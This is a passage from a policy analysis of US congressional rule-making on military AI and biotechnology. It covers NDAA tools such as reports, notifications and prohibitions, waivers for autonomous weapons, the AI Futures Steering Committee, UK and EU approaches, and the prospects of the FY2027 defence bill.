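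Anthropic made essentially this argument in its emails to the department. It is stronger than the company's argument about weapons, because weapons already have a dedicated directive and a body of international law, while surveillance law has a gap that only a legislature or the courts can close. Rozenshtein agrees that "lawful" now covers much more than it used to. But he points out that intelligence agencies may need AI to find real threats in public information, so a total ban would have drawbacks.

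Slotkin's bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee's text would both limit the Defense Department's use of AI for domestic surveillance. The waiver that the committee left out concerned weapons, so omitting it does little for privacy. The effect of a surveillance limit depends largely on whether it covers data that the government buys or finds in public. A clause that forbade only surveillance without a legal basis could still allow the million profiles, because officials would say they already had a legal basis for them.

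A stronger rule would make the Defense Department get a court order, or at least record a specific reason, before using AI to combine bought data about an identifiable American. It could exempt searches for foreign agents' known accounts and routine security checks that employees have consented to. Congress would also have to decide whether to cover other agencies. A rule for the Defense Department alone would cover the National Security Agency, which is part of it, but not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security, which have more reason to watch people inside the country.

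### Choices in Britain and the European Union

The British House of Lords investigated before anyone proposed a law. Its committee on AI in weapon systems spent most of 2023 taking evidence and published *Proceed with Caution* that December. The committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, to guarantee human control throughout a weapon's life, and to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It also wanted Parliament to have a central role in later decisions.

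The government's reply in February 2024 accepted much of the general approach but declined to adopt an official definition. It said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Without a definition, Parliament would struggle to check that statement. The inquiry did give members a public body of evidence and made ministers explain themselves. It required few resources and no forecast. But the committee could not compel the government to act, and the unelected Lords have a weaker claim to democratic authority than Congress.

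The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is broad and binding, but it does not apply to systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The legislators' main reason was that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. They also thought international law was a better framework for regulating weapons.

The exemption depends on how a system is used, not on who made it. If an army lends its facial recognition software to the police, the police use falls under the Act. A company that sells the same product to armies and hospitals must follow the Act for its hospital sales, and its military customers may benefit from the testing and documentation the Act requires. Each of the 27 member states must decide whether its parliament will write any rules for software that only soldiers or spies use.

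## How Congress writes rules for military AI and biotechnology

The US Congress puts most of its rules for military AI and biotechnology into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act authorises defence programmes and sets policy for them, while separate spending laws fund them. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades. Few other bills become law, so members attach proposals to it that would probably never get a vote of their own.

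In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Many push the Defense Department to adopt AI faster, while others require standards or oversight. Congress has also used the annual act for larger purposes. The Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, began as a proposed amendment to it.

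Writing rules into the act has drawbacks. It usually runs to more than a thousand pages, and members vote on the final text as a whole, often within days of seeing it. The 1998 rule that treated commercial satellites as weapons was a single section of such an act. In theory Congress can correct a mistake the following year, but it took 14 years to correct this one.

### Six tools, from weak to strong

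Congress can use the act to ask for information, require officials to do something, or forbid them from doing it. The table gives a real provision for each main tool, starting with the weakest.

| Tool | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Report | FY2025 act: yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons | Congress learns what the department did |
| Notification | FY2026 act, section 1061: notice of each waiver of the weapons reviews | Congress learns of one decision soon afterwards |
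| Required plan | FY2026 act, section 1513: a security framework for AI systems | The department must adopt a policy but chooses most of its content |
| Certification | Senate FY2027 bill, section 876: the Army must certify that its senior buying officials are qualified | Somebody must vouch for a fact |
| Spending limit | Senate FY2027 bill, section 802: less travel money until reports on software buying arrive | Officials lose something by delaying |
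| Prohibition | FY2026 act: ban on DeepSeek and certain other foreign AI products | The department may not use the product |

The examples of certification and spending limits come from *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Neither concerns AI, and neither had become law by early December 2026. Section 876 combines the two tools by limiting the Army secretary's travel until the Army makes the certification. Travel money is a good target because cutting it inconveniences the people responsible for the delay and takes nothing from the troops.

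The order is only a rough guide to strength. A prohibition with a generous waiver may restrict the department less than a certification that an independent tester has to sign. A ban on a named product is easy to apply but narrow; the ban on DeepSeek, for example, does not cover an equally risky model from a company Congress does not know about.

Congress can easily require reports, and the requirements accumulate. This year's bills would repeal about 40 of them, which suggests that Congress doubts they are all needed. A report on autonomous weapons is useful only if a member or aide reads it and asks questions.

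A required plan can also produce less than Congress hoped. Section 1513 requires the department to write security standards for AI systems, covering dangers such as disloyal insiders and corrupted training data, and to apply them to contractors. The department must weigh the benefits of better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy had already favored speed, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department could therefore meet this requirement and still give security very little weight.

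### Three years of rules on autonomous weapons

Congress has gradually tightened its supervision of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. In the act for fiscal year 2024, it required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The briefing must explain the reasons for the change. Members would probably notice the change itself without a briefing, because the department publishes the directive. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive. If it finished on the last day, 3 September, the briefing was due by 3 October, when the new policy could have been in force for a month.

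The act for fiscal year 2025 added a requirement for annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. The reports show Congress how the policy works in practice, including which weapons skipped the reviews under a waiver. But Congress can't judge how strict the reviewers are from a list of approvals without knowing how many weapons they turned down. A weapon approved just after one report might not appear in another for almost a year.

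Section 1061 of the fiscal year 2026 act shortens that delay for waivers. The department must notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days, describe the weapon, give its reasons and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice may have a classified annex but must itself be unclassified, which makes it easier for a member to object publicly.

Suppose the deputy secretary waives the reviews for a new attack drone on 1 March and expects the waiver to last 90 days. Forces can start using the drone on 2 March, but Congress may not hear about the waiver until 31 March. By then, three-quarters of a 40-day campaign like the one against Iran could be over.

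If the department then extends the waiver in June, it may not have to tell Congress again. Basumallik and colleagues want an amendment that would require the department to update Congress whenever a waiver lasts longer than originally estimated, and regularly if a waiver has no end date. Otherwise an old waiver could stay in force for years without appearing in the annual reports.

The directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons creates a larger gap. These weapons need no senior review, so they need no waiver. If officials misclassify a weapon, none of the three laws clearly requires them to tell Congress.

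None of the laws lets Congress stop a weapon. A member who dislikes a waiver can call a hearing, hold up a nomination or propose cutting off the money. To force the department to withdraw a weapon, Congress would have to pass another law, probably over the president's veto. The notices are still useful because they give members something specific to object to, and an official who must justify a waiver in writing may be less inclined to grant it.

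### A committee for advanced AI

Section 1535 of the fiscal year 2026 act comes closer than any of these to anticipatory governance because it concerns systems that don't exist yet. It requires the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to prepare for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

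The committee must write a policy for evaluating and adopting such systems, forecast how the technology will develop, and study how it would affect operations, training and budgets. It must also propose safeguards to prevent misuse and keep appropriate decisions with humans. The committee has to assess where adversaries' AI programmes are heading and develop ways to counter the threats. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

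Guston defines anticipatory governance as a combination of foresight, integration and public engagement. The committee has plenty of foresight work to do. It also has some integration, since technical officials sit alongside the people who run the armed services and set policy. But the law doesn't require public engagement, and the members are mostly senior officials.

The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. They have the authority to carry out its ideas, but they are also among the busiest people in the department.

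Congress gave the committee no staff or budget and required it to meet only once every three months. If the department set it up by the deadline of 1 April 2026, it might meet three or four times before reporting. Four two-hour meetings would give the members eight hours together for six large assignments. They would almost certainly leave the work to subordinates, who might write an acceptable report but couldn't settle a dispute between the Army and the Air Force. A dozen full-time analysts would cost perhaps $3 million a year, a tiny fraction of the more than $1.1 trillion the bill authorises.

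Basumallik and colleagues report that, as of 30 June 2026, no public document showed that the committee had met or even existed. This doesn't prove that the department missed the deadline, because the law doesn't require an announcement. In March Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, asked Hegseth to have someone brief congressional staff on the department's plans within 60 days.

The committee lasts until 31 December 2027, but Congress did not ask it for anything specific after the January report. It could spend the remaining 11 months revising its forecasts and checking whether the armed services had followed its policy, or it could stop meeting. Congress could make that less likely by requiring a second report in the autumn, listing which recommendations the department had accepted, rejected or ignored.

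### Eighteen months for a framework

The department already uses many AI models, and section 1533 of the same act requires it to assess them. A team led by the chief digital and AI officer must write a standard framework covering performance, testing, security and ethical principles. The team must also set guidelines for buying future models. The framework is due on 1 June 2027, and the department must finish assessing its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. Congress allowed 18 months from December 2025 for the framework and 25 for the first assessments.

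Developers release new leading models several times a year. If each of the four companies that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025 replaced its best model every six months, they would release 12 new models before the framework was due and 16 before the assessments were due. The length of software task that models can complete nearly tripled in the first half of 2025. If it kept tripling every six months, it would grow 27-fold over 18 months and nearly a hundredfold over 25. This extrapolates a long way from one short period, so it isn't a forecast, but even a much slower trend would leave the department assessing very different systems from those Congress had in mind.

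The long deadline is defensible because the team has to agree on tests that suit everything from a maintenance program to a targeting system, and a rushed framework might be useless. A good framework can also outlast any particular model if it tests how well a system does a job. An assessment goes out of date much sooner, since one completed in December 2027 would be little help in judging a new model installed the following February. The framework should therefore require another assessment after a major change.

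The department is meanwhile trying to buy AI faster. The president's June 2026 memorandum gave it 120 days to review its purchasing so that it could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. That deadline fell on 3 October, about eight months before the assessment framework is due. By the time the framework is due, the department may already depend on models it had no standard way to assess. Congress could have reduced this problem by requiring a short interim checklist within six months and the full framework later.

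Section 1533 has better reporting requirements than section 1535. The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of important milestones, starting with the creation of the team, which was due by 1 June 2026. Members can therefore find out before 2028 if the work is late.

The definition of a "major" system is a more serious weakness. It excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those used only for research, development or testing. The law also requires the team to match its assessments to the risk of each use, but the number of users is a poor guide to risk. For example, the definition would cover an assistant that summarises meetings for 50,000 employees but not a program that helps 40 planners choose bombing targets.

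The 500-user cutoff may even exempt the systems that replace the most people. Maven as a whole has far more than 500 users, but a specialised tool that saved as much labour as Maven did for one Army corps could fall below the cutoff because it needed so few users. Congress could keep the 500-user test for ordinary software and also cover any system that supports targeting, nuclear operations or surveillance of Americans, however few people use it.

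### Ethical principles for military biotechnology

Congress has given much less attention to what the armed forces may do with biotechnology than to military AI. It created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in the defence act for fiscal year 2022, and the commission issued its main report in April 2025. In *Define Department of Defense Principles for Ethical Use of Biotechnology*, the commission recommends that Congress direct the department to write ethical principles after consulting industry, academics, civil society and local communities.

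The commission starts from the American promise never to have offensive biological weapons, but says this promise no longer covers all the ways biotechnology could cause harm. It wants the department to consider, for example, "performance optimization", meaning treatments that make troops stronger, more alert or more resistant to disease. The principles would deal with informed consent, whether a treatment is reversible, and whether its effects could pass to a soldier's children. They might also cover uses that affect the environment.

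Ordinary medical ethics doesn't settle these questions. A soldier may feel less free than a civilian to refuse a treatment, for fear of losing a promotion or a place in the unit. Someone who agrees to a permanent change at 20 will still have it decades after leaving the service, and a heritable change could affect descendants who never enlisted. Rules would be easier to apply if they were written before such treatments became routine than after thousands of soldiers had taken them.

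The commission uses military AI as its model. In 2018 the first Trump administration published an AI strategy, and the next year an advisory board proposed five ethical principles for the department. The comparison supports starting early, but it also shows the limits of principles. Such principles did not stop Hegseth from demanding in 2026 that suppliers drop their own restrictions, and officials can easily disagree about what broad words such as "responsible" mean. A specific rule, such as a ban on heritable changes without a vote in Congress, would be harder to reinterpret.

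Congress adopted part of the commission's programme in the fiscal year 2026 act. According to *Biotech policy is getting attention on the Hill* (2025), the act has separate biotechnology provisions, including some on ethical and responsible development and use. The act creates a senior biotechnology official and a Biotechnology Management Office, supports new manufacturing capacity, and calls for storing biological data from defence projects in a form that AI can analyse. It also restricts certain foreign suppliers.

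Most of this is meant to help the department develop and buy biotechnology. The same office could eventually help enforce ethical limits, but it will have little reason to do so if Congress judges it by how quickly it delivers products. Congress could give the ethical work to someone who reports separately and must tell members when a project departs from the principles.

### The path of the 2027 bill

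The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 began with support from both parties. In June the House Armed Services Committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12, and the Senate committee approved its own by 18 to 9. On 14 July Senate leaders tried to bring the bill to the floor, which takes 60 votes if anyone objects, but the vote was 50 to 46. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports that Democrats objected to the administration's handling of the war with Iran and to the size of the budget.

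Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 to 212, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the count as 219 to 206. The Senate never took up its version. Staff from the two committees have instead been negotiating a compromise since September, so most senators have had no chance to amend the AI provisions on the floor.

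In mid-November the law firm Holland & Knight still thought the bill would probably become law, but only after negotiators removed or changed many of the House's partisan provisions. Its analysis, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026), also notes that Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was unsure whether President Trump would sign a compromise. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the act for fiscal year 2021.

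By early December, the defence bill's passage depended on a separate dispute over government funding, which was due to run out on 11 December. Democrats wanted to ban spending on offensive operations against Iran in exchange for new money for munitions. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that on 3 December Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with a stopgap spending measure. Thune said the defence bill had "come together" well enough to pass. Leaders had not yet released a text.

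But other key lawmakers are increasingly worried that the defence bill could fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). Both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. A dispute over a blockade of Iranian ports could therefore stop the rules on autonomous weapons from becoming law.

Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could limit detailed rules on autonomous weapons to one or two years, so that it has to revise them. An annual bill suits that plan well, provided the bill passes each year.

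### What each chamber would add

The House and Senate bills overlap less on AI than on most military subjects. The table compares their main provisions on AI and related biology.

| Subject | House bill | Senate committee's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Policy update within a year | Detailed standards in statute |
| AI failures | Department-wide programme to report and fix incidents and vulnerabilities | Incident repository for autonomous weapons |
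| Buying and deploying AI | Faster deployment; power to remove certain AI platforms | Competition between suppliers, government rights over its data, no dependence on one vendor |
| AI agents | No comparable provision | Systems for using agents widely, with security standards |
| Effects on personnel | No comparable provision | Studies of how GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform, affects staff and readiness |
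| Biology | Prize competition; a trial cloud laboratory to produce research data | Standards for judging biological threats from AI models; limits on sharing genetic sequences with foreign entities of concern |

The House's incident programme would cover AI throughout the department, from development to everyday use, so it could find problems in ordinary software before they appear in weapons. The Senate committee's rules on competition address the difficulty the department had when it tried to replace Anthropic. Being able to change suppliers easily would help the department drop an unsafe model, but it would also help it drop a supplier whose safeguards it dislikes.

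Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the directive's waiver for urgent military need would survive under the new weapons standards in the Senate committee's text. If it did not, Congress would have abolished the waivers only a year after requiring notice of them in section 1061. Negotiators could avoid a later argument by stating whether the waiver remains.

The Senate committee would also let the department create a command for robotic systems, but the department is already planning one. According to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, a memo published on 3 December sets deadlines of early January for a nominee to lead the Autonomous Warfare Command and next October for establishing it. Officials still want Congress to give the command special powers to buy equipment. Members could grant those powers on condition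 that an independent office tests what the command buys.

Because so few other bills will pass, members are also trying to attach AI rules that have little to do with running the armed forces. Lau and colleagues report that Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support adding limits on AI chip exports. Congress might also try again to override state AI laws, an idea that negotiators dropped shortly before last year's bill passed. Each addition attracts some supporters but gives other members a reason to vote against the whole bill.

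### The incoming majorities

Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control on 3 January. Smith is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee and Jack Reed the Senate one. The Senate committee based its weapons text largely on a bill Reed co-wrote, so he would be well placed to bring the text back if this year's bill fails.

Smith says his party's first priority on the committee will be oversight of the department and the administration. He wants more public testimony from senior officials, a revived investigations subcommittee, and a close look at contracts and financial support for private companies. Other Democrats and their allies plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how federal agencies use AI for surveillance. They haven't agreed on who should lead this work. Some incoming chairs oppose a special House panel on AI because it would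 take subjects away from their own committees.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and assess the causes of AI malfunctions. The caucus can advise other members but has no power to demand documents.

Democrats will have large new majorities, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but they will not be able to legislate alone. They will need four more senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so they would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

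Congressional committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature, which makes existing reporting requirements more useful. A chair who receives a notice under section 1061 can call the official who granted the waiver to testify. The steering committee's report on advanced AI is due four weeks after the new Congress convenes. If it doesn't arrive, Smith and Reed can publicly ask the steering committee's two leaders how often they have met.
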